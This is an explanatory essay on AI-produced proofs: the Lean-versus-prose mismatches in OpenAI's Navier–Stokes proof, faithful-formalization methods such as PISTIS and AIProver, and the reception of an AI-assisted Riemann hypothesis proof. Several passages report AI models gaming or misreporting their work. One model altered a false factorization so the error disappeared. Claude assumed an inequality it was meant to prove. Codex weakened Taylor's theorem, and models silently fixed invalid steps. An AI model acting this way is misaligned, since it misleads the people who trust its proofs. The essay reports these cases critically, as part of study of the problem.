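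The Lean version proves the breakdown theorem. OpenAI describes its repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" the 166-page paper, which is a weaker claim than saying that it formalizes the paper's arguments. Hansen and his coauthors document two places where the versions differ, but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

### One derivative too many

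Lemma 8.6 of the written proof concerns a function F on a square whose opposite edges are joined, so that F repeats in both directions. F has average zero, and the lemma solves

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

for a function φ that also has average zero. It then bounds φ in terms of F. Let ‖F‖ᵣ be the largest absolute value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r. For each m, the two versions contain these bounds, in which C and K are constants that may depend on m:

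- Written: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean bound is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F. The extra derivative comes from a difference in how the two versions add up a Fourier series, which writes F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Solving for φ means dividing each wave by a number that can be as small as a multiple of 1/|k|, so the wave can grow by a factor proportional to |k|. Taking m derivatives of φ can add a factor of |k|ᵐ. Control of m + 4 derivatives of F contributes a factor of 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so the terms shrink like 1/|k|³.

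The number of pairs k with size near n grows in proportion to n, so the series behaves like the sum of n × 1/n³ = 1/n², which is finite. With one derivative fewer, it would behave like the sum of 1/n, which is infinite, so the written proof uses as few derivatives as this method allows. The Lean proof instead applies a more general lemma from the same repository. That lemma requires m + 5 derivatives, four beyond order m + 1, and leaves terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴.

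The two bounds can differ greatly. For a wave that oscillates 100 times across the square, each further derivative multiplies the height by 2π × 100, or about 628, so the Lean bound is about 628 times larger, ignoring constants.

The Lean proof of the theorem does not use the sharper estimate, so this discrepancy does not affect the theorem. The written count also appears to be right, given the bound on the divisors, so the written argument is probably correct here, but its estimate has no formal proof. Related Lean lemmas also require the fifth derivative, and some bound other kinds of derivatives, so a reader cannot compare them directly with the written lemma.

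### A different route to the pressure bound

The other discrepancy is in the proof of Lemma 10.5, which shows that two solutions with velocities u and v must be the same. Let w be the difference between the velocities and π the difference between the pressures. The proof looks at w inside a region of radius about R by multiplying it by a smooth cutoff function, which is 1 near the centre and fades to 0 further out. It then has to bound an integral that measures the effect of π where the cutoff fades. In the bounds below, A measures the size of the gradient of w inside the cutoff, B measures the size of w itself, and C is a constant that does not depend on R:

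- Written: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

The last terms of the two bounds agree, since 1/R times R^(−3/4) is R^(−7/4), but the other terms differ because the Lean bound contains A and the written one does not. An earlier inequality in the paper bounds B in terms of A but not A in terms of B, so we cannot use it to derive the written bound from the Lean one.

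The arguments differ too. Both proofs use Riesz transforms to express the pressure in terms of the velocity, and both rely on a limit to how much these operators can enlarge a function. The written proof cites a theorem that gives this limit when functions are measured by the power 3/2 of their size. The Lean proof uses the limit only for the power 2, where it follows easily from Fourier analysis. To work with that power, it uses a Sobolev inequality, which bounds a function by its gradient, and this is how A enters. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time between the start and the end of the period, whereas the written bound holds at almost every time.

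The theorem is again unaffected, because the Lean proof reaches it by a different route. The written bound can probably serve the same purpose, since B is at most a constant times A + 1/R, which makes the leading term of both bounds about A^(3/2)/R when A is large. But Lean has not checked whether the written proof applies the cited theorem correctly, so a specialist still has to check that.

Nobody knows how many other discrepancies there are. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the mismatch was found only after two weeks of detailed checking. Hansen and his coauthors also showed both estimates to GPT-6 Astra, which took a little over three minutes on each to describe the differences. Their prompts named the estimate and said they suspected a mistranslation, so the results don't measure how well the model would find mismatches unaided. They expect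 substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but they have examined it only briefly.

### The replies

OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, Deutschlandfunk Nova reports. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. Kevin Buzzard, who has long used Lean, told a Royal Society meeting in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

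OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it implies that the Lean proof does not establish that the written one is correct. If there are two proofs, Lean has verified only one, and the written one needs referees like any other paper. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians consider the written proof worth understanding because it came with a Lean version. The Lean version shows that the theorem is true, which makes a written proof worth having, but it does not show that these 166 pages contain one.

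### When the difference matters

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore the mismatch between the formal proof and the written one. The Kepler conjecture, for example, is a theorem even though its formal proof does not follow the 1998 papers.

The mismatch matters to a mathematician reusing an intermediate result. Suppose a later paper has a function F whose first four derivatives are under control but whose fifth is not. The written Lemma 8.6 would bound φ itself, but the Lean lemma would not apply. If the author cites the written lemma as "verified in Lean", that claim is false, and papers that build on the later paper will repeat it.

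Students and teachers need the argument itself. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the Navier–Stokes proof. The Lean code contains a different calculation for the pressure bound, so a reader who gets stuck on that step cannot find the missing details there. A wrong written proof that people accept because of its Lean version would be worse, since it would teach a method that does not work and could mislead future AI models, which learn from the mathematical literature.

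Credit also depends on which argument a proof uses. IT之家 reports that several experts told Scientific American that OpenAI's proof superficially resembles earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa but does not seem to follow their approach. Anyone making such a comparison has to say whether they mean the written proof or the Lean proof, because one could use an earlier idea that the other does not.

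These uses require different degrees of correspondence. Reusing lemmas requires only that each written lemma have a formal counterpart with the same hypotheses and conclusion, since the lemma is then true even if its written proof is wrong. Teaching or crediting the method also requires the steps inside each proof to correspond.

### Translating a proof faithfully

A translator who wants to test the written argument, and not just the theorem, can follow four rules:

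- Write one formal lemma for each written lemma, and one for each numbered estimate inside a proof.
- Keep the order of the steps and the division into cases.
- Add no hypotheses and weaken no conclusions.
- If a step fails, leave a placeholder and report the failure instead of finding another way round.

Each numbered estimate needs its own lemma, because someone who matched only the lemmas could miss an estimate inside a proof, such as the pressure bound in the proof of Lemma 10.5. The translator should also confirm that the main theorem uses the formal lemmas. Hansen and his coauthors found another pressure estimate in OpenAI's repository that Lean checks but the proof of the main theorem apparently never uses.

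Applied to the cubic, the rules produce this template, in which `have` introduces an intermediate claim and `sorry` marks a missing proof:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factorization :
      x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
    sorry
  have product_nonneg : 0 ≤ (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
    sorry
  rw [factorization]
  exact product_nonneg
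```

The last two lines work because the conclusion follows from the two claims. But neither placeholder can be replaced with a proof, because both claims are false at x = 0, where they become 1 = −1 and 0 ≤ −1. A faithful translator would stop there and report the counterexample. The model in the experiment instead changed the factorization, which removed the error from the formal version.

Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, used similar rules to formalize proofs about numerical algorithms. They told the AI models to put each proposition in its own Lean file, so that the files followed the structure of the written proof. Claude sometimes made an inequality a hypothesis when it should have proved it, so they added a warning to the prompt: "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem."

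The warning helped, but sometimes it had to be repeated. One proof needed Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex proved only the one-variable version. When Tekriwal and colleagues reminded it of the warning, Codex restored the full statement and left a placeholder for the proof, which the proving system Aristotle then completed in under 12 minutes. So a placeholder alone, unlike a counterexample, is not evidence that a step is wrong.

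Relying on Mathlib can also make a translation differ from its source. In another of their cases, the written theorem was about real matrices, but Claude stated it for complex ones because Mathlib defines some of the concepts it needs over the complex numbers. The general lemma that led to the fifth derivative in the Navier–Stokes code had a similar effect. A reviewer should look especially closely at steps where the translator used a ready-made result that does not quite fit.

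### PISTIS: Euclid sentence by sentence

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) turns such rules into a system called PISTIS and tests it on Euclid's *Elements*. A model first splits the written proof into pieces and writes a formal claim for each, with placeholders for the proofs. This template must meet the first four conditions in the table. The model then fills in the proofs, and a program checks the fifth condition.

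| Condition | What it requires | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The pieces, in order, make up the whole written proof | A program |
| Atomicity | Each piece makes one assertion, with its assumptions marked | An expert |
| Atomic faithfulness | Each formal assertion and assumption means the same as the written one | An expert |
| Order | The formal assertions come in the same order as the written ones | A program |
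| Citation | Every proposition that a piece cites appears in the formal proof before that piece's assertion | A program |

The model may add smaller lemmas while filling in the proofs, but it may not change the template. If it cannot prove a claim, it can try to refute it by proving the opposite or by finding a case that satisfies the hypotheses but not the claim. For the cubic, x = 0 is such a case.

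Euclid's Proposition I-6 shows what the conditions rule out. It states that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that AB is longer than AC, cuts AB down to the length of AC, and obtains a smaller triangle that would have to equal the whole, which is absurd. Lean would also accept a proof that places the triangle on its own mirror image, but that proof is unrelated to Euclid's argument. LeanEuclid, an earlier set of formal proofs, comes closer but works through both cases, AB longer and AC longer, where Euclid treats only one. PISTIS keeps Euclid's single case and proves that the other follows by symmetry, so if the symmetry were false, attempting to prove it would expose the error.

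Mao and colleagues applied PISTIS to 92 propositions from the first three books. Fourteen researchers and students compared its proofs of 30 propositions from Book I with LeanEuclid's, without knowing which were which. For fidelity to the written steps, they rated PISTIS 4.52 on average and LeanEuclid 3.68. In a separate test on 15 propositions, the full method completed every proof. The same model without its special instructions and tools completed six, with 12 hours for each attempt.

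PISTIS also found problems in the text. Mao and colleagues count 52 gaps, including 33 unproved assumptions and two wrong citations. One citation refers to Proposition I-9, on halving an angle, where the proof needs I-10, on halving a line. That mistake comes from the modern edition, not from Euclid. PISTIS also refuted an AI-generated proof that wrongly claimed a certain angle was a right angle.

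These results are encouraging for short proofs in a field with a well-developed formal language, but such proofs are very different from a 166-page paper on fluid dynamics. An expert has to judge whether each formal claim means the same as the written one, and this is much of the difficulty when the proof is unfamiliar. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that perfect faithfulness is impossible. A formal proof must fill gaps that the written one leaves, so it always contains something the author did not write.

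### AIProver and the missing test

Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) target research mathematics in *AIPROVER*. They trained an open model with 119 billion parameters to translate theorems and proofs into Lean, while a search program improved the software that gives the model its tools. They define a translation as acceptable if Lean accepts it, it has no placeholders, the formal theorem means the same as the written one, and the formal proof follows the written strategy, including its intermediate lemmas.

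The system got the first three properties right in at least one of four attempts for 36.7% of 771 theorems whose proofs had no public Lean version, compared with 15.7% for the original model. Adding AIProver to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code raised the success rate from 41.9% to 79.8%.

None of these figures measures whether the formal proof follows the written one. Jana and colleagues left this out of the training reward because the only tests they know of rely on AI judges, which they consider slow and inconsistent. A translation that proves the right theorem by an entirely different argument can therefore earn at least 90% of the full reward. Jana and colleagues also cite *FaithformBench*, which tested whether models correct invalid steps without saying so and found the practice to be pervasive.

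An episode at Meta supports their caution about AI judges. In spring 2026, the company announced that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon found serious errors. Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but one of these users, Jack McCarthy, said he could not find a single accurate formalization among them.

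Hansen and his coauthors argue that the difficulty of translating proofs faithfully is fundamental. Suppose a text defines n as the smallest whole number for which x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 always works. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation can therefore set n = 0 and r = 1/(n + 1) = 1, and prove (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1 without an error message. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the definition. For more complicated equations, no program can determine in every case whether the number exists, and therefore whether to refuse.

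This rules out a perfect translator for every possible text, but not a careful one for a particular paper. Similarly, people can prove that a particular program stops even though no general test can decide this for every program. A translator can require a proof that each defined object exists, and leave a placeholder if it cannot find one.

When a valid Lean proof exists, a company can also write new prose from the Lean code. Hansen and his coauthors object that someone must still check that the new prose matches the code, and that its argument matches the original paper's. The second check is unnecessary if the new text replaces the original. The first should be easier than translating prose into Lean, because every definition and lemma already has an exact meaning in the code. For Navier–Stokes, replacing the original would mean publishing the bound with five derivatives and the pressure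 argument that Lean accepted, and withdrawing the claim that the code formalizes the 166 pages.

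## Accepting a result before anyone understands it

After the checks, people still have to decide what to do with a result that nobody understands. A number theorist who wants to rely on the theorem in a paper only needs it to be true. A prize committee deciding whether anyone has earned a million dollars for it also needs to know whose ideas the proof uses and whether other mathematicians accept it.

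### A verdict in five lines

A verdict is more useful when it covers the statement, the formal proof, the written argument, novelty and human understanding separately. It should list who checked each part and how, because "checked" can mean anything from a second run of the model that produced the proof to a report by three specialists. It also needs a date, since some of the findings can change within days.

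Some authors already publish most of this. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean version. The author reports that he or she read the full main text, reviewed the appendix proofs, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The paper also lists the comparisons that Lean does not cover, and a file in its repository explains where the formal statements differ in form from the written ones. Readers can't tell how closely the author reviewed the appendix, but they know that Lean has checked it.

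The table applies the form to three results as they stood in early December 2026. For the Riemann hypothesis, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides a record of machine checks and a partial written account. For the October release, *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives OpenAI's count of machine-verified manuscripts as 162, higher than the 127 in early press reports. The other 560 have no Lean version. From this release, the table uses the first of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew, because its error is public.

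| | Riemann hypothesis | Navier–Stokes | Withdrawn October manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Right. Experts had read Mathlib's version, and two programs matched the theorem to it | Right, in the opinion of Hansen, who compared the code with the paper. It covers only versions C and D of the prize problem | No outside check reported. The claim may still be true |
| Formal proof | Valid. Several independent checkers accepted it | Valid, according to OpenAI, whose model GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked it | None |
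| Written argument | None at release. Rubinstein's draft leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved | Open. Mathematicians thought it correct, but two of its estimates differ from the Lean code | Wrong. OpenAI's audit or outside experts found a sign error |
| Novelty | New theorem. Rubinstein has listed published results that the code uses | Disputed. Buckmaster and Alpöge say OpenAI used their ideas, which it denies | No outside check reported |
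| Human understanding | Partial. Alpöge says he has not mastered the surrounding mathematics | Slight. James Maynard found it hard to learn anything from it | Unknown. Finding one error does not require understanding the rest |

International Business Times reports that a separate study, written entirely by people, claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge's. If that proof turned out to be valid, the two would share the credit for being first, but Alpöge's would be no less valid.

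Before OpenAI withdrew the October manuscript, its written-argument line should have read "no outside check reported". That entry is probably still right for many of the other 559 manuscripts without a Lean version. It means that nobody should build on a manuscript without checking it first, even though the manuscript may be correct.

### Using a theorem without understanding it

Some uses of a theorem need only the first two lines. In 1976, Gary Miller published a test for whether a number is prime, and Eric Bach later worked out how much of it a computer has to run. For an odd number n, it is enough to try every base up to 2(log n)², provided that the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, that means about 106,000 bases. If n passes them all, it is prime, and the programmer doesn't need to know why the hypothesis is true. (Mathematicians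 have since found tests that do not depend on it.)

The programmer needs the right version of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the classical version, which concerns the zeta function. Miller's test depends on the other theorems in Alpöge's library, so the relevant evidence is the records by Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland, who checked all five main theorems.

Number theorists have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then …". They can now drop the condition, but it would be wise to keep a note such as "this uses Alpöge's theorem, for which only a formal proof is complete". Then, if someone finds a fault in the checking, others can find the results that depend on the theorem.

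Reusing the proof's method on a new problem requires understanding the argument, but when Alpöge released the proof, the only complete version was 17 million lines long.

### Shortening the Riemann proof

Much of that length was unnecessary. Alpöge said the code contained a lot of obvious garbage but did compile, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

A program can remove the simplest kind of garbage, lemmas that the main theorems never use, but this would not have made the proof readable. When Rubinstein ran the independent checker nanoda, it found 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations on which the five theorems depend. Reading one a minute for 40 hours a week would take about 12 years. To make the proof much more readable, somebody had to replace long arguments with shorter ones.

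Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude and released two new versions on November 25. Press accounts give different lengths for them because *Riemannsche Vermutung* (2026) leaves out comments and blank lines, while heise online's *Riemann hypothesis* includes them:

| Version | Lines of code only | With comments and blank lines |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | About 76,000 | About 113,000 |
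| For reading | About 300,000 | About 477,000 |

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* gets its 99.6% by comparing 76,000 lines with the original 17.4 million. If the original figure includes comments and blank lines, the shorter version should be counted the same way, at 113,000 lines, and the reduction is about 99.3%.

The version for reading is four times as long as the compact one. A short formal proof can combine many steps in one command, but a reader needs to see the intermediate claims and some explanation. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) argues that formalization should aim at "illuminating the process" and give equal care to human and machine readers. The longer version is closer to that aim, but Claude wrote both the code and the explanations, and a person has to judge whether the explanations fit the code.

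### What people have understood so far

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into 14 components. It describes one hard estimate about prime numbers, then two well-understood steps from the estimate to the hypothesis. A reader can follow those two steps without knowing why the estimate holds.

The guide introduces the second part with a weighted sum over prime powers. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. Then define

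G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over n up to y and γ is Euler's constant. For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The sum is 9.114, and G(10) is about 1.861. Subtracting log 2π and dividing by √10 leaves about 0.007. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, this last quantity stays between about −0.046 and 0.046 however large y becomes.

Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G. If the zero has real part 1/2, the wave's height grows like √y, so dividing by √y keeps it bounded. If the real part were 0.6, the height would grow like y to the power 0.6, and after the division it would still grow like y to the power 0.1, so the quantity would eventually leave the band. Waves go up as well as down, so an upper limit on G is enough to rule out such a zero.

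Alpöge and Claude's proof establishes an upper limit of this kind for suitable combinations of such sums. The combination stays below x to the power 1/2 + 9ε for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), where ε can be arbitrarily small and Y arbitrarily large. With ε = 0.001, the exponent is 0.509. A zero with real part 0.6 would break this limit once Y is large enough, so no such zero exists, and a smaller ε excludes zeros closer to the line. The zeros that the hypothesis concerns are symmetric about the line, so excluding those to the right also excludes those to the left.

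The hard part is proving the limit. According to Root.cz, Rubinstein explains the basic argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be large. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. The proof uses far more elaborate objects, and specialists are still working out how they connect to the primes.

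Rubinstein's draft, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, covers only the zeta function. It grew from 164 pages on November 21 to 265 the next day. The draft deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which is an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates it derives from the literature. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so it shows only that the thirteen hypotheses imply the Riemann hypothesis. The draft states this and identifies what it takes from the Lean code, so other people can work on the missing parts one at a time.

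Others have attempted to write out the whole proof in prose. Root.cz describes a 1,687-page account from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and a 1,155-page one by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI did much of the work on both, and no one has yet completed an independent human review of either. A group in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform, Aleph, to produce an article in a few days. He told srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that it appeared to be the first text to cover the whole proof. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED Japan that mathematicians working together could get a readable version below 10,000 pages, perhaps below 1,000. Naskręcki's version is already close to 1,000 pages, but only the AI systems that helped write it have read it in full, so it may not be readable yet.

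### Why every new version needs its own check

The compact code is a different proof of the same five theorems, so the original's certificate does not cover it. A rewrite can introduce an extra assumption or change a statement, just as a first draft can. Rechecking Lean code takes little time. According to *Riemannsche Vermutung*, Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on November 26, one day after its release, and neither he nor Sutherland found errors. A failure in the compact version would not have affected the original proof.

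Claude helped find and shorten the proof, and Rubinstein also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run his checks of the original. This overlap may worry some readers. He published the scripts and a dated log, so anyone can repeat the checks without Claude.

Prose has no such test, so a reviewer has to compare each written lemma with its formal counterpart and then judge whether the written reasons are sound. The illustrated guide links its components to 107 of the nearly 1.5 million Lean declarations that the theorems use. Those 107 are presumably the most important and a sensible place to start, but the written accounts will contain many claims that nobody has matched to a declaration. Until someone does, the verdict's written-argument line should list each account separately, with how much of it a person has checked.

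### DeMillo and Lipton against machine proof

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton would object to calling Alpöge's code a proof. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* against plans to prove computer programs correct by machine. They held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because others read the proof, criticize it, simplify it and use its ideas elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton now apply this view to OpenAI's October manuscripts and raise three objections.

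Specification is the translation of a mathematical idea into exact definitions. Euler's formula says that the corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside it gives 4. Euler could not exclude these solids because the necessary concepts did not exist, and mathematicians took another century to find the right definition. An AI model that writes its own definitions could make a similar mistake and prove the wrong theorem.

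This is a serious problem for an obscure October result whose formal statement nobody else has written. It hardly affects the Riemann hypothesis, which has a short statement that specialists published before the proof existed. Euler's example also favors formal proof, because he could leave the meaning of "solid" vague in prose, whereas a proof assistant would have rejected the argument until he stated the conditions it needs. DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, since several provers have just accepted a proof of one of the most famous theorems.

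DeMillo and Lipton's second objection is that someone has to check the checker, then the compiler that built the checker, and so on. They wrongly include the AI model's reasoning and its translation into Lean among the things a mathematician must trust. Lean's kernel checks the finished code however the model arrived at it, and people can read the final statement themselves. The objection is stronger when applied to the checking software. DeMillo and Lipton report that during what Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", the kernel accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and that nanoda, a separate checker, missed the errors too.

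If so, two checkers with separate code can fail together, and nanoda's approval of the Riemann proof is weaker evidence than it seemed. The approvals from con-leche and con-ron then matter more, because those checkers have formal proofs of their own reliability. Efforts to understand and explain the proof also provide evidence of its correctness, and this evidence does not depend on the checking programs. A software fault might let one false lemma through, but the lemma would also have to remain after a rewrite that removed 99% of the code, and specialists working through the argument would have to miss it.

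DeMillo and Lipton also warn that a single false lemma in a shared library could make every later result worthless, because anything follows from a contradiction. This is a good argument for keeping huge machine-written proofs out of Mathlib until people have examined them. Alpöge's library builds on Mathlib, but nothing in Mathlib depends on his code, so a fault in it could not spread that way.

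The third objection, about usefulness, is the hardest to answer. DeMillo and Lipton ask what anyone gains from an unreadable proof, even a perfect one. They argue that mathematicians value proofs for techniques they can apply elsewhere, and sometimes learn from refuting a wrong one. An unreadable proof conveys only whether it has been verified. Hansen and his coauthors think even a bare yes or no on the Riemann hypothesis would be useful, but that much of the interest in the problem comes from the techniques a proof might provide.

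Later work partly answers DeMillo and Lipton. According to Root.cz, Axiom Math announced on November 29 that it had extended the method to another family of functions, the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number fields. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and relies on exactly three additional axioms, which are meant to state published theorems. Somebody still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems, so the formal-proof line for this result should read "valid if the three axioms are right". Still, the extension came only nine days after the original proof, which nobody could fully explain. DeMillo and Lipton could reply that people understand the extension no better than the original, and for now they would probably be right.

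They end by challenging any AI company that claims an important theorem to send someone to explain it at an American Mathematical Society meeting and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks at its meetings, and treats acceptance as an invitation to discuss the work, not as a certificate of correctness. Such a talk would be a good way to test whether the speaker understands the proof, but a poor way to test whether the theorem is true. Alpöge might struggle to answer detailed questions about parts of his own proof, but that would not make the theorem false.

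### Must a proof be intelligible?

De Toffoli and Duede make the case for understanding on philosophical grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They write that a proof gives its reader a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In practice mathematicians often trust one another, but in principle each could check the argument alone. This requires a proof to be intelligible and shareable, and a file that only a computer can follow is neither in the usual sense.

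However, running a checker also differs from taking Alpöge's word for it. Anyone with the exported file and a suitable computer can run nanoda on it in half an hour. They have to trust the program, but they can test it on other proofs and compare it with other checkers. De Toffoli and Duede themselves describe the standard explanation that written proofs work because someone could in principle turn them into formal ones. On that explanation, the formal proof justifies the theorem, and the written proof is evidence that a formal one exists.

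Their standard also makes it unclear when something becomes a proof. If Rubinstein and his colleagues eventually explain every part of the argument, the same 17 million lines could fail to be a proof in November but correspond to one a year later. It seems simpler to say that the theorem had a valid formal proof all along and that people gradually came to understand it. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this description and still insist that a formal proof nobody yet understands lacks most of what mathematicians want.

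Eugenia Cheng made a similar point more sharply in The Observer, comparing the AI proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering (quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The comparison is fair to people who value the process of finding a proof, but an AI proof is enough for someone who only needs the result, such as a programmer using Miller's test.

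Hindustan Times called the Lean check "as close to a confirmation as anyone is going to be able to offer" for now. The case for accepting it rests partly on the record of human referees, who took a decade to notice that Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was wrong. The Lean and Mathlib communities also certified the Riemann proof without asking whether anyone understood it. Lean's developers may have an interest in its reputation, but Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their own checks at universities and reached the same result. A more important limit is that the certificate covers only the first two lines of the verdict and does not support any of the written accounts that have appeared since.

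### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had tried to agree on standards before any of these releases. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), dated June 2, grew out of a conference at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. According to the declaration, mathematicians value proofs for the certainty they provide and for helping people understand why a theorem is true.

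It makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of their arguments, however much a machine contributed. It also asks professional organizations to hold automated results to standards that fit the risks. These might include human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission. Results should still appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books, because a press release or blog post cannot replace review.

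An author in Alpöge's position can take responsibility for the formal statement and for the code passing the checkers. According to Mint, he wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", so he can hardly take responsibility for each step the way a traditional author does. If he had waited until he could, the people now explaining the proof would have had nothing to work on. His proof also came with a formal version that outsiders could check. A company that releases hundreds of manuscripts without formal versions has much less excuse, because it leaves readers to take on the authors' responsibility.

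The declaration and machine certification are compatible. The Mathlib Initiative endorsed the declaration in September and the certification of the Riemann proof in November. Naskręcki, who wrote the 1,155-page account, was also in the group that drafted the declaration.

### Where such results can be published

The declaration notes that many journals, publishers and professional organizations already have guidelines on disclosing the use of AI. Disclosure does not settle whether a journal should accept a proof that its author cannot vouch for. The declaration leaves more detailed publishing rules to professional organizations. Its suggestion that people describe the central arguments is a reasonable starting point. A journal could publish a paper that states the theorem, explains the main ideas and relies on checked code for the details, as long as the paper says which parts a person has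 read.

Marco Trombetti, a professor in Naples, wants a separate place for results that are not ready for a journal. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) describes a site where mathematicians can publicly correct AI-generated proofs, simplify them and trace their sources. He has posted some AI-generated proofs himself, as claimed solutions to problems in group theory, and says he has not checked every detail. The site would record separately who generated a proof, who verified it and who made it understandable. That would give people credit for the kind of work Rubinstein is doing, which journals may treat as mere exposition. However, a site full of unchecked proofs may attract few qualified readers, as much of the October release did.

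### The million-dollar question

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each Millennium Prize Problem, including the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, requires a solution to answer the official problem, to have appeared in a qualifying outlet at least two years earlier, and to have general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide.

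A qualifying outlet normally needs a named editorial board and a refereeing process in which experts verify the paper. The institute can relax these conditions if its chosen experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. It might do so for a proof whose main evidence is computer code, but only after publication. It also refuses to consider supplementary material from the author, so a short paper whose proof is in a code repository might not count as a complete solution.

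The institute may look at independent articles, conferences and awards to judge acceptance. If it then decides that a solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. The rules don't require the author to understand the proof. But referees and other mathematicians will need to understand a good deal of it before they write articles about it, so the requirement of general acceptance may have much the same effect.

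The rules allow only people to receive an award, and they do not mention AI. The institute must pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it may include the people who published them in the award. This could matter for Navier–Stokes, where credit is still disputed. The BBC reported that researchers have less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in Alpöge's, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

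On November 22, the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" and expected it to take time to understand, International Business Times reports. He also said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". He told the BBC that the institute had not decided about the prize.

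The institute does not have to decide soon. As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete, human-readable account of the proof, so the two-year period had not begun. If a journal published one in June 2027, the institute could make the award in June 2029 at the earliest.
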